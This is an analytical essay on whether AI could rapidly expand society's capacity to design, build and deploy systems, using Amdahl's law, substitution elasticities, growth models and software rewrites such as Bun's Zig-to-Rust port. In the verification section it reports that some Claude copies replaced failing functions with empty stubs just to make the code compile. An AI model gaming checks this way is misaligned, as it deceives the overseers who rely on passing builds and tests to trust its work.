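# Could AI make the capacity to build and deploy systems grow rapidly?

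## What the capacity to build and deploy systems consists of

Implementation capacity is the ability to take a complex system from an idea to working use, at whatever scale people want. The term comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on molecular nanotechnology. He asks what people could build with AI and how quickly, whereas most discussion of AI concerns what the models can do, such as writing a program or proving a theorem. He argues that AI could speed up all the work needed to produce a system such as a power grid or a fleet of drones, including the work of expanding implementation capacity itself. If he is right, economic and military changes that once took decades could happen much faster.

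Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives the fullest definition of implementation capacity, as the end-to-end ability to "design, develop, produce, deploy, and adapt complex systems ..." Drexler's *The Platform* describes these systems as "sociotechnical", meaning that they include both machinery and the people and rules that make it work. A waterworks, for example, has pumps and pipes, but also operators, a tariff and an inspector who can shut it down. Because the definition requires scale, a laboratory that can build only a single prototype of an excellent water filter has shown skill in design and development but very little implementation capacity.

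### The five stages

Drexler divides the work into five stages: design, development, production, deployment and adaptation. He says that the boundaries are soft and the stages overlap. Throughout his discussion of them, he uses "AI can" to mean what AI can eventually do as it becomes more capable and more general. For example, a town might need a new water-treatment plant because its old one fails its tests every summer.

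Design turns a goal into a specification and then into a plan. The town has to decide how many litres a day it needs, how clean the water must be, what it can pay to run the plant, and what should happen in a flood. Engineers compare options, such as sand filters and membranes whose fine pores strain out microbes, and draw up plans for the best one. Drexler expects AI to help throughout, by talking with clients to clarify their aims and by generating candidate designs from physical principles and past projects.

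In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) had already sketched how a design service of this kind might work. One layer of software talks with the client and turns their words and sketches into an informal description. Another translates that description into technical specifications. The core process repeatedly generates designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. The client stays involved throughout, and Drexler considers this oversight valuable because engineers cannot build what people want without asking them.

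In development, engineers test whether the design works. The water company runs river water through a small pilot unit on the riverbank, finds that the membranes foul faster than the simulation predicted, and changes the cleaning cycle. Drexler describes this stage as alternating between testing and redesign until a prototype becomes a working system. AI would build and test the prototypes faster, gather the performance data, and use it to correct the design.

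Production means making the physical parts, such as membranes, pumps, valves and control cabinets. Drexler expects robots to cut cost and time here, and he adds that AI could design specialised machines that are faster and cheaper than robots. His example is a continuous-motion assembly machine that puts together more than 300 million units of one product a year and can do nothing else. Such a machine suits valves better than a concrete tank cast for a single site. Drexler's argument about growth depends on his observation that production systems are themselves products of the same workflow, because somebody has to design, develop and install the membrane factory too.

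Deployment covers distribution, integration and use. Trucks bring the equipment, crews pour foundations and connect the plant to the mains and the grid, operators learn to run it, and the health authority tests the water before anyone drinks it. Drexler would have humans direct the work and AI do most of the rest, including transport, assembly and setup. Conversational interfaces could explain the plant to its operators, who would then need little training. He doesn't mention permits in this discussion, but he covers regulation in a different essay.

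Adaptation begins when the plant is running and problems appear. In its second August, an algal bloom clogs the intake. AI could monitor performance, recognise the problem early and collect complaints from the people who drink the water. The remedy might be a small change to the dosing software, or it might be a new intake, in which case the town has to repeat the whole chain from design onward.

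### Four neighbouring ideas

Implementation capacity is different from the capability of AI models. A model's capability is what it can do when someone gives it a task, and researchers measure it with tests. A model that can produce a full set of drawings for a water treatment plant in an hour is remarkably capable, but it adds to implementation capacity only to the extent that people can use the additional drawings to produce more clean water.

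Invention is also narrower than implementation capacity. A chemist who finds a better membrane material has invented something, but most new water plants contain no invention and still take years to build. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will affect the economy mainly through deployment across ordinary work. It disputes a popular view, which the research group finds among the heads of leading AI companies, that the main effect will come from automating research and development. Implementation capacity includes both channels, since research contributes to design and development, and much ordinary work is in production and deployment.

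Diffusion is the spread of a working technology among the people and organisations that could use it. It overlaps with deployment, but installing the plant in one town is deployment, while diffusion depends on whether a thousand other town councils hear of the design, trust it, find the money and vote for it. Diffusion can therefore be very slow even in a country with idle construction crews and full warehouses.

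GDP, the market value of what an economy produces in a year, is a poor short-run measure of implementation capacity, though growth in that capacity would probably raise GDP eventually. A country can raise its GDP by pumping more oil from existing wells without becoming able to build anything new. It can also move its engineers and factories from making cars to making missiles, which changes the military balance a great deal but may barely change GDP.

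### Lead time and throughput

Building and deploying systems "faster" can mean shortening lead time or raising throughput. Lead time is the calendar time from the decision to build a system until it is in use at the intended scale. Throughput is how many systems, or how much output, the chain delivers per year. Either can improve without the other improving.

An industry can increase the number of systems it finishes each year (its throughput) without shortening the time each one takes (its lead time), and vice versa. Suppose a water plant takes five years from the decision to build it until it supplies water, and a country's water industry finishes two plants a year. About ten plants are then under way at any time, because work in progress equals throughput multiplied by lead time (Little's law). If the industry trains a second set of crews and opens a second membrane factory, it might finish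 four plants a year, but a town that orders one would still wait five years. If better design tools and quicker tests instead cut each project to three years, while the one membrane factory still makes only enough for two plants a year, each town waits less but the country still gets two plants a year.

Which improvement matters more depends on the intended scale. If the system in question is one plant, its lead time is simply L, the years that one project takes. If the system is a national network of N plants, and the industry finishes r of them a year, the last plant opens roughly L + N/r years after the programme starts. With illustrative figures for a network of forty:

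| Case | Years per plant (L) | Plants finished per year (r) | Plants under way at once | Years until all forty run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 | 2 | 10 | 25 |
| More crews and factories | 5 | 4 | 20 | 15 |
| Quicker projects | 3 | 2 | 6 | 23 |
| Both | 3 | 4 | 12 | 13 |

Taking two years off every project barely shortens the national programme. A single town in a drought, however, benefits only from those two years and gains nothing from a second membrane factory. AI could change either quantity. In *AI Prospects*, the overview of his essay series, Drexler expects generative models to speed up design and flexible automation to speed up production, and concludes that the two together will speed up deployment. In the table's terms, quicker design mostly lowers L and more productive factories mostly raise r, so evidence that AI speeds up design is not evidence that it makes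 factories more productive, or the reverse.

### From AI services to implementation capacity

The idea grew out of Drexler's objection, in the 2019 report, to a common picture of superintelligence in which a single artificial agent rewrites its own code and becomes more powerful with each revision. He proposed treating research and development as a collection of tasks that people can inspect, rearrange and automate piece by piece. He argued that if AI will eventually speed up every human task, it will also speed up the parts of AI research that people still do. AI technology would then improve itself through an increasingly automated research process, without a self-rewriting agent. Drexler listed jobs that advanced AI would do in this process, including interpreting requests, suggesting implementations, developing and testing systems, monitoring them in use and upgrading them.

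That list already resembles the later five stages without the factory. But its products were AI services, and Drexler excluded applications with direct effects on the world when he discussed how fast the research loop could run. His later essays cover such applications. *AI has unblocked progress toward advanced nanotechnology*, which he mailed to subscribers in March 2024, discusses molecular machinery, and its online version names "general implementation capacity" as the key concept of the series. That December, *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* added the term "hypercapability" for the far end of the process, an ability to develop and scale up solutions quickly across an extraordinary range of problems. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* then drew together twenty-seven articles written over two years. It treats intelligence as a resource that provides implementation capacity.

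Drexler's essays are conditional analyses, not forecasts. He assumes that people have solved certain hard problems, above all keeping very powerful AI steerable, then reasons backward to what success would require and forward to what it would allow. In *AI Options, not 'Optimism'*, he writes that "odds are for spectators," while participants weigh options. He gives no date for any stage of the workflow, and he notes in the December 2024 essay that one can expect rapid progress eventually without expecting it soon.

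The essays do not keep strictly to that method. In *The Bypass Principle*, Drexler says that AI-driven change will happen faster than many people expect, and the synthesis says that bottlenecks that appear binding will often break. These are claims about pace, and evidence can count against them despite the conditional framing.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler on AI for more than a decade and warmly recommends him, also finds gaps. He warns in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that the writing is abstract and dense and "shies away from some questions." One question he lists as missing is which of the many impacts would come first. Commenters on his post on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One described the synthesis as mostly "vague big metaphors that fail to explain anything mechanistically", and another wanted Drexler to substantiate his points "instead of just saying things".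 The synthesis is the easiest essay in the series to criticise, since Drexler had the AI model Claude summarise his earlier essays and then steered and edited the result, and Cotton-Barratt conceded that it was a bad place to start. But the complaint also partly applies to *The Platform*, which gives each stage a paragraph or two and does not estimate how much faster any of them would become.

### The argument in five premises

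Put together from the essays, the case that AI could make implementation capacity grow rapidly runs as follows.

1. AI can do much of the work in every stage. Drexler means the physical stages as well as the ones that happen on a screen.

2. No stage that stays slow will hold back the rest for long. A bottleneck is a stage or task that limits the whole however fast or cheap the others become. Drexler, in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, grants that relaxing a single bottleneck in research brings only incremental change, and says that breaking all of them would mean a revolution.

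3. People can bypass obstacles in organisations and law. To bypass an obstacle, in Drexler's sense, is to reach the goal by a route that avoids it, as when customers leave a rigid manufacturer for a more agile one.

4. People can use the added capacity to expand capacity. The case is plainest in AI research, where Drexler, in *The Strategic Calculus of AI R&D Automation*, describes complex integration work shrinking from years of human effort to months or weeks. He expects something similar in robotics: better robots attract more demand, which lowers their cost and supplies more training data, and the effects compound as robots spread through supply chains.

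5. Competition will push actors to use it. Drexler holds that competitive dynamics narrow everyone's choices in the near term, so that a firm or a government cannot easily decline an advantage its rivals are taking.

Each of these premises matters for a different reason. Suppose AI did most of the work in every stage and no bottleneck remained, but the gains never went back into building more factories, robots and AI systems. Every town would get its plant sooner and more cheaply, but the improvement would stop there. Reinvestment could turn that one-time improvement into continuing growth. Without competitive pressure, the capacity could go unused. And a single remaining bottleneck, such as having to test a pilot unit on the riverbank through a full year of seasons, would set a minimum lead time for every new design, however many factories were available to build it.

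## Why one slow stage holds back the whole

When the stages of a project follow one another, its lead time is the sum of their lengths, so speeding up one stage can save no more than the time that stage used to take. Gene Amdahl, a computer engineer, made this point in 1967 about machines that could split only part of a program among several processors. His formula, Amdahl's law, fits any sequence of steps. If the stages take t₁, t₂ and so on, and AI makes them k₁, k₂ and so on times faster, then:

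overall speed-up = (t₁ + t₂ + …) ÷ (t₁/k₁ + t₂/k₂ + …)

For example, a new kind of water plant might take 12 months to design, 24 to develop, 18 to produce and 18 to deploy, or 72 months in all. These figures are invented, and they leave out adaptation because lead time ends when the plant is in use.

| What AI speeds up | Months until the plant is in use | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 | 1 |
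| Design, ten times | 61.2 | 1.18 |
| Everything except deployment, ten times | 23.4 | 3.1 |
| Everything except deployment, without limit | 18 | 4 |
| All four stages, ten times | 7.2 | 10 |

If design were ten times faster, the town would take a little over five years instead of six. Making design instantaneous would save only about five more weeks. Because deployment takes a quarter of the original time, speeding up the other stages can't make the whole more than four times faster.

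Speeding up the slow stage also becomes more valuable as the other stages get shorter. Halving deployment time at the outset saves nine months out of 72, which makes the project 1.14 times as fast. Halving it after the other three stages have become ten times faster saves the same nine months out of 23.4, which makes the project 1.6 times as fast.

*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies Amdahl's law to scientific progress. It lists tasks that AI mostly doesn't speed up, including collecting samples from the ocean floor, building a $10 billion telescope and certifying an aircraft as safe. How much these tasks hold back a project depends on the share of its total time they take, which varies widely between fields.

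### What changes the sum

The law holds only if each stage starts when the previous one ends. A company can overlap stages by ordering pumps and building its membrane line while engineers are still testing the pilot unit. If production starts a year before development ends, the project takes 60 months instead of 72. That makes the whole project 1.2 times as fast without speeding up any stage, a slightly larger gain than from tenfold faster design. The company may have to scrap finished parts if a late test changes the design, a risk that vaccine makers accepted during the Covid-19 pandemic. Simulations that predicted the test results more reliably would reduce this risk.

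The law also treats the length of each stage as fixed, but how long development takes depends on how good the design was. Suppose the 24 months consist of four rounds, each with one month of redesign, one month of building and four months of running river water through the prototype. Making the redesign ten times faster saves 3.6 months. Producing designs good enough to need only two rounds saves 12 months, even though each test takes as long as before. Combined with a tenfold faster design stage, cutting those two rounds would shorten the project to about 49 months, a speed-up of 1.46 instead of 1.18.

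Drexler expects savings of this kind. He imagines AI systems replacing a long series of meetings between users and developers by talking with all of them in parallel, checking their requirements for conflicts and proposing options. He also expects AI to produce designs that satisfy regulations from the start, so nobody has to adjust them afterwards. He doesn't estimate how many rounds either change would remove.

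Running many projects at once completes more of them in a given time but doesn't shorten any of them. Within a single project, parallel tests can sometimes replace successive ones. Engineers with four prototypes could test four membranes in the same six months, if they don't need the result of one test to choose the next membrane. Cheap prototypes would therefore shorten development mainly in fields where tests don't depend on earlier results.

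### Saving labour and saving time

Drexler's essay on bypassing obstacles contains a much more hopeful calculation. He writes that automating 90% of a production system could make human work about ten times as productive, and that people who dwell on the other 10% will miss how disruptive this could be. The figure comes from the same formula, with hours of work in place of months. If a plant takes 1,000 hours of human work and machines take over 900 of them, each remaining hour supports ten times as much output. This holds only if the 90% is a share of hours. If machines take over nine out of ten tasks that together account for only half the hours, human work becomes only twice as productive, and less than that if people have to supervise the machines.

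Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that if humans must still handle one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. People released from the other tasks could do the remaining one. With 1,000 workers spread evenly over twenty tasks, each task has 50. If machines take over nineteen tasks and all 1,000 workers move to the twentieth, it has twenty times its former staff. Output can then rise twentyfold if the machines expand the other nineteen tasks to match.

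The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if a welder can become an electrical inspector and 1,000 people get through twenty times as much of the task as 50 did. Binder also predicts that by the time output has grown twentyfold, people will probably have worked out how to automate the last tasks too, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on this. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, an essay on growth theory, supports the weaker conclusion. In the models it examines, the task with the slowest productivity growth sets the economy's long-run growth rate, but partial automation can still bring a temporary burst of growth.

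Both claims concern the amount of human labour behind each unit of output, not how long a project takes. Suppose that 12 of the 18 months of deployment are spent sampling the plant's water through every season before the health authority lets anyone drink it. One technician can do this part-time, and replacing her with a robot or sending twenty more technicians would not shorten it. Even if every other step were instantaneous, the project would take 12 months, so the speed-up could never exceed six. Ignoring the last 10% makes sense if the aim is to save wages, but not if the aim is to supply a town with water sooner and the last 10% includes the sampling.

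Such a wait needn't limit throughput, since a thousand plants can do their year of sampling at the same time. But it slows growth that depends on reinvestment, because a factory contributes nothing to building the next one until it opens. Binder's longer analysis, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, accounts for this delay separately from labour, treating materials in a half-built factory as capital that earns nothing. It cites build times of one to two years for most factories and 168 days for Tesla's Shanghai plant. Even with machines doing all the work, an average wait of two years for buildings cuts Binder's maximum growth rate by more than a third.

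### When one task can partly replace another

The times taken by stages in a sequence add up, but an economy is more flexible, because people can often make do with less of one thing by using more of another. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which the ratio between the amounts of two tasks changes when their relative price changes by 1%. If drawings become 1% cheaper relative to site work, and a firm then uses 0.5% more drawings for each hour on site, the elasticity is 0.5.

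Suppose a firm that installs pumps spends half its money on drawings and half on site work. More detailed drawings help the crew, who make fewer mistakes and dig fewer trenches in the wrong place, but somebody still has to dig. At an elasticity of one half, the firm's output is multiplied by

1 ÷ (s/x + (1−s)/y)

where s is the share of cost that goes on drawings, x is the factor by which the amount of drawings grows, and y is the factor for site work. This is Amdahl's law again, with shares of cost in place of shares of time. If site work stays the same (y = 1) and drawings become unlimited, the term s/x vanishes and output rises by a factor of 1/(1−s), which is two for this firm.

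The next table shows how much the firm's output grows at different elasticities when AI gives it more drawings but the site crew stays the same.

| Elasticity | Twice the drawings | Ten times the drawings | Unlimited drawings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.25 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 1.39 | 2.55 | 8 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 | no limit |

The elasticity hardly matters if drawings only double, but it matters more than anything else in the calculation for the enormous increases that people expect from AI. If it is below one, both tasks are essential and output has a ceiling, which disappears at one or above.

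Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has applied this reasoning to the whole economy. He calls the essential tasks weak links, and his standard example is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer, as Jones (2026) puts it in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. That is the factor 1/(1−s) with s at 0.02. For other elasticities, Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the general formula, in which σ is the elasticity:

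output multiple = (1/(1−s)) raised to the power σ/(1−σ)

At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, unlimited software raises total output by less than 1%. They also consider machines doing unlimited cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do at a computer, which they put at a third of GDP. That raises total output by only 18%.

As evidence for a low elasticity, Jones and Tonetti cite estimates for capital and labour that run from about 0.3 to 0.7, which in their model are upper limits on the elasticity between tasks. But these estimates come from ordinary changes in wages and prices, so they are a weak guide to a thousandfold increase in one kind of work. Jones and Tonetti also point to computers. If the elasticity is below one, people buy more computing as it gets cheaper but spend a smaller share of their income on it. The share of American business income that goes to computers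 has indeed fallen, from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. But the share rose during the late 1990s, when computing was also getting cheaper, which fits an elasticity below one only if firms were giving computers new tasks.

The results are sensitive to the elasticity chosen. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, the version published in the summer of 2026 supposes that AI replaces all cognitive labour and counts that labour as half of all inputs. GDP then rises by 19%. That result fits an elasticity of 0.2, which Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes to Jones. This calculation therefore raises the assumed share of cognitive work from a third of the economy to half,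 but its lower elasticity cancels almost the whole effect. At an elasticity of one half, the same replacement would double GDP. Jones likewise says that making seventeen links out of twenty infinitely strong can have modest effects. If the links have equal shares of cost, the formula gives a factor of 1.6 at an elasticity of 0.2, but a factor of 6.7, which few people would call modest, at one half.

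The formula also holds the output of the remaining tasks at its present level, which explains most of the difference between Jones's and Binder's estimates. Jones and Tonetti consider a future in which machines can never do 5% of tasks. They calculate that unlimited automation of the rest would multiply output by 20 to the power σ/(1−σ), or about 3.6 at an elasticity of 0.3. Binder gets a twentyfold gain from the same 5%, but his workers move to the remaining tasks, which the formula leaves out. If people started out doing all the tasks and then moved into the remaining 5%, output would be multiplied by 3.6 times 20, or about 72. Binder's twentyfold gain is the result when tasks cannot substitute for each other at all, so he is being cautious on this point.

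His figure holds only if the one task in twenty is a twentieth of the work that people do now. By Jones and Tonetti's count, machines already perform about four-fifths of the tasks in American private business. If people keep 5% of all tasks, that is roughly a quarter of what they do today, and the workforce on those tasks could grow only about fourfold. This changes the result for cognitive labour a lot, since half the workforce might need other work, but it hardly changes the unlimited-software result, because the software industry is too small to release many workers.

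Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, build a similar limit into a model with an intelligence sector and a physical sector. AI grows at the pace of computer science, while the physical sector grows more slowly. In their view, both standard economics and forecasts of explosive growth neglect this difference.

### Effort moves to whatever is scarce

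These calculations all assume that the list of slow tasks stays fixed. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that people will change it. In the Jones–Tonetti model, research adds to a single stock of ideas, which raises productivity across all tasks in a set pattern, and nobody can direct research at the task holding up the rest. Coey expects intense economic incentives to direct it there.

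The water plant shows how strong the incentive could become. Deployment takes a quarter of the original 72 months, but 77% of the new total once the other stages are ten times faster. An engineer who used to work on membranes then has a strong reason to work on foundations and pipe connections instead. Jones accepts the premise, noting that weak links are the source of scarcity and so earn high returns.

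The low elasticity of substitution that lets one slow stage hold back the whole can also strengthen the pull of investment towards that stage. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models machines that improve at a task as they gather data on it. When tasks cannot easily replace each other, capital flows towards those with little data and automation keeps spreading. If tasks are easy to substitute, capital may instead go to the ones machines already do well, and automation may stall within a small set of them.

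There is some historical evidence for this. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if the set of automated tasks in American private business had stayed as it was in 1950, at least 87% of the productivity growth between then and 2023 would have disappeared. By this estimate, most of the growth came from automating more tasks, and better machines for the tasks already automated would have achieved little on their own. The figure is rough because ChatGPT estimated which tasks machines did in each decade. It also falls to 57% if the elasticity is 0.1 instead of 0.3.

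But removing bottlenecks has always been rewarded, and those rewards have never produced explosive growth. American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the computer. The reply to Jones succeeds only if AI makes the search for solutions faster than before, or makes the remaining bottlenecks easier to remove. Coey suggests two ways this could happen. AI systems might act as digital workers, whose number can grow with investment as the human workforce cannot. AI might also make people more productive at the bottleneck tasks, a possibility that Jones and Tonetti exclude by treating machines and people as perfect substitutes within each task. Coey concedes that such extensions are far easier to suggest than to model.

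Bayesian Investor goes further and argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, so the blog tracks the rate of automation and the arrival of general-purpose robots instead. This is right about tasks that are slow because workers are scarce, since factories can make more robots. It doesn't cover a year of water sampling, which isn't slow for lack of workers. Research could shorten the sampling too, for example by finding a laboratory test that predicts in a week how the plant will behave in August. Somebody would still have to check the prediction against at least one real August, and the health authority would have to accept it.

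## Software, where AI has gone furthest

Software is the most favourable test of Drexler's argument, because copying a program costs almost nothing and people can do every stage of the work on a computer. Suppose the water company wants a new program to control its dosing pumps. Its engineers ask the operators what the program must do. Programmers write the code, colleagues review it, and automatic tests compare its output with known answers. Production is just copying a file. The company then installs the program at each plant and maintains it by fixing faults and adding features the operators request.

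AI has changed writing code more than any other step in building and deploying software. By Amdahl's law, its effect on the whole process depends on how long the other steps take, and there is much less evidence about those.

### Two large rewrites

In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Zig leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and memory leaks in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program can run. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code well about a year.

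He first spent three hours with Claude on rules for turning Zig patterns into Rust ones, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Then up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it, and another applied their corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change and had instructions to assume it was wrong. The first full translation didn't work at all, and at one point the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until every test passed on six platforms.

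In a project of similar scale, GitHub, the code-hosting company, rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub took a more gradual approach, making the old and new code work together, replacing one piece at a time and shipping releases throughout. People reviewed the work in 128 pull requests, which are proposed changes that need approval before joining the main code. Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) points out that the headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 of AI use. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, adds that this engineer had a team supporting him.

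| | Bun | Copilot agent runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | more than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days until the code was merged | about 14.5 weeks |
| Staff | one engineer | one engineer for most of the work, with a team behind him |
| Cost of AI use | about $165,000 | about $120,000 |
| Engineers' estimate without AI | three people for a year | a team for a year or two |

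Nobody ran either project without AI for comparison, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. But an optimistic guess probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 11 days and a year. Both engineers also doubt that their companies would have done the work without AI. Toub (2026) writes in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents", and Sumner says he would have kept fixing the same kinds of bug forever.

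### Why a rewrite is easier than a new product

Sumner didn't have to ask anyone what Bun should do, because the old program already did it. He also had a test suite that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. On one platform, it made almost 1.4 million checks in more than 60,000 tests. Willison (2026) says it served as a conformance suite, a set of tests that any correct version of a program must pass. An agent could therefore find out within minutes whether its latest change worked, without waiting for a person.

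The tests saved time as well as helping with quality. The port added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful reading, one person would need about 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read them all. If Sumner had insisted on that, he would have cut three years of human work to one, a much smaller saving than the one he got. Instead, he read samples of the code, checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies, and relied on the tests for the rest.

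The water company's new pump program has no old version or test suite. The operators may disagree about what should happen when a sensor fails, or may not know until they have used a prototype for a month. AI can write the prototype in an afternoon, but the operators would still need to use it for a month.

Old systems can lack these advantages too. In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, van Deursen discusses a Microsoft job advertisement with the goal "1 engineer, 1 month, 1 million lines of code." He admires the ambition but calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise a multi-million-line system in months. Sumner has since exceeded the advertised rate, so the goal no longer looks absurd as a claim about speed. But van Deursen's warning still applies to a bank or ministry whose system has few tests and whose original programmers have retired.

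Despite its tests, Bun's port introduced 19 known regressions, things that worked before and then broke. One came from a placeholder number that a copy of Claude had left in the code. The placeholder cut the number of long file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the new limit. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions and counts 128 old bugs that the new version no longer has.

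The 11 days end when the new code replaced the old in Bun's main codebase, which was before ordinary users received it. Anthropic's own coding tool switched to the new version a month later, on 17 June. On 8 July, 55 days after the merge, Sumner was still offering it to the public only as a test version. By then his team had gone through eleven rounds of security review and set up continuous tests that feed random input to the program. If a hand-written version had also needed those 55 days, the project would have taken 420 days without AI and 66 with it. That makes the project about 6 times faster with AI, compared with 33 times for the translation alone, and any further wait for the full release would lower the figure.

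### More code and more finished work

According to the news site Infobae, Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. These figures show that people at a leading AI company now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it, but not that the company finishes 45 times as many useful things.

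The amount of code written is a poor measure of output because code varies so much in value. The Bun port produced a million lines that were meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. When code takes less time to write, engineers are also encouraged to write more tests, try ideas they will throw away, and build small tools for a single use. This work can be worth doing, but it is worth less per line than the code they wrote when writing took longer.

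Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, examines how much we can infer about research speed from an increase in code. If the rest of the job strictly limits progress, faster coding can increase even the amount of code only so much. Suppose an engineer spends half her week coding and half on other work, such as talking to users. If coding became instantaneous, she could spend the whole week on the other work and complete twice as many features, with twice as much code. A 45-fold increase in code would therefore mean that AI had also sped up the other work, that each feature now used far more code, or that much of the code served purposes that hadn't been worth the effort before. The figure alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

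Controlled trials avoid this problem by timing finished tasks. METR (2025) had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the slowdown it found is out of date, and METR (2026) reported in February that later data pointed to a speed-up. By then the method had become unreliable, partly because developers no longer wanted to do some tasks without AI.

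The developers' mistaken impression of their own speed is still relevant because many current figures are self-reported. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report and concluded that the company's staff survey on AI use gave little evidence about risk. It objected to the survey's small sample and wording, and cited its own earlier findings that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

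In May 2025, Microsoft began testing an AI agent on the millions of lines of code at the core of .NET, its platform for building programs. Over ten months the agent submitted 878 pull requests, and the .NET team merged 535 of them, according to daily.dev's summary of the team's published figures. The agent succeeded in 85% of cleanup tasks but only 55% of attempts to make the code run faster. Better setup instructions raised its overall success rate from 42% to about 71%. It did well on mechanical tasks with a clear scope and struggled with judgments about architecture. The team found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

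Such a bottleneck can lengthen lead times. Suppose a team's reviewers can handle ten changes a day, and AI raises the number submitted from eight a day to fifteen. Throughput rises from eight to ten, but the queue grows by five a day. After twenty working days, 100 changes are waiting and a new one takes two weeks to reach a reviewer. The team could avoid this by hiring reviewers, rejecting poor changes automatically or submitting fewer changes. The .NET figures count merged changes, not releases, so they don't show whether users got improvements sooner.

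### When output grows faster than people can check it

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on this problem. In their model, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what AI can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They think this explains why chatbots, images and short pieces of code spread first, since people can judge them in seconds.

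They expect the gap to lead to unsafe deployment as well as delay. A firm that releases unchecked work keeps the profit and passes part of the risk to others, so skipping the check can be in its own interest. Fewer people may also be able to check code, because people learn to judge code by writing a lot of it, and AI is taking over the junior work. If AI checks AI's work, both may miss the same faults, which gives people false confidence.

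The Bun port supports part of this. When Sumner asked for the code to compile, some copies of Claude replaced the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but did nothing. He had to change the reviewers' instructions to stop this. The .NET team also warns that AI-written tests may treat a program's existing mistakes as correct behaviour. Such a test fails when somebody fixes the mistake.

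But the port also counts against the claim that human checking must limit everything. One person could accept a million lines of code because several machine checks worked in different ways: the compiler, a large test suite that people had built up over years, and reviewers that hadn't seen the author's reasoning. Building good tests takes human effort, but people can reuse them for every later change. The limit therefore weakens in fields where somebody can write down what a correct result looks like, but remains severe in other fields.

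### Code with proofs

To address the verification problem, Drexler proposes having AI produce software along with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. Unlike a test, which checks particular cases, a proof covers every case the specification describes. A small, trusted program can check each step of the proof, so nobody has to read the code or trust the AI that wrote it. Drexler argues that software which strictly meets its requirements has often been infeasible only because such methods cost too much. He expects AI's growing skill in both coding and formal mathematics to remove that obstacle.

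In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof for seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on the tools. At that rate, a proof for a program the size of Bun would take about 1,200 person-years.

AI has already made it easier to prove small programs correct. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., September 2025) tested whether ordinary language models could write code with proofs from thousands of formal specifications. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, but on only 27% in Lean, which requires more explicit proofs. Models have improved a lot since then, so these figures are a lower bound on what current models can do. However, the problems were short, and a proof for a large program has to cover how thousands of parts interact.

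Bun's port relied on a much weaker guarantee. Rust's compiler proves, in effect, that ordinary Rust code can't make certain memory errors, whatever input it receives, but it doesn't check whether the program gives the right answers. About 4% of Bun's new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers turn off some of these checks, often to work with older libraries in other languages.

A proof can show that code meets its specification, but not that the specification is what people need. The water company could prove that its program never doses more chlorine than the specified limit, and still poison the town because somebody typed the limit in the wrong units. Using the old program as the specification doesn't solve this, since a perfect translation preserves its mistakes. Sumner found one such mistake in Bun, a counting error that had passed unnoticed from the Zig code into the Rust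 code.

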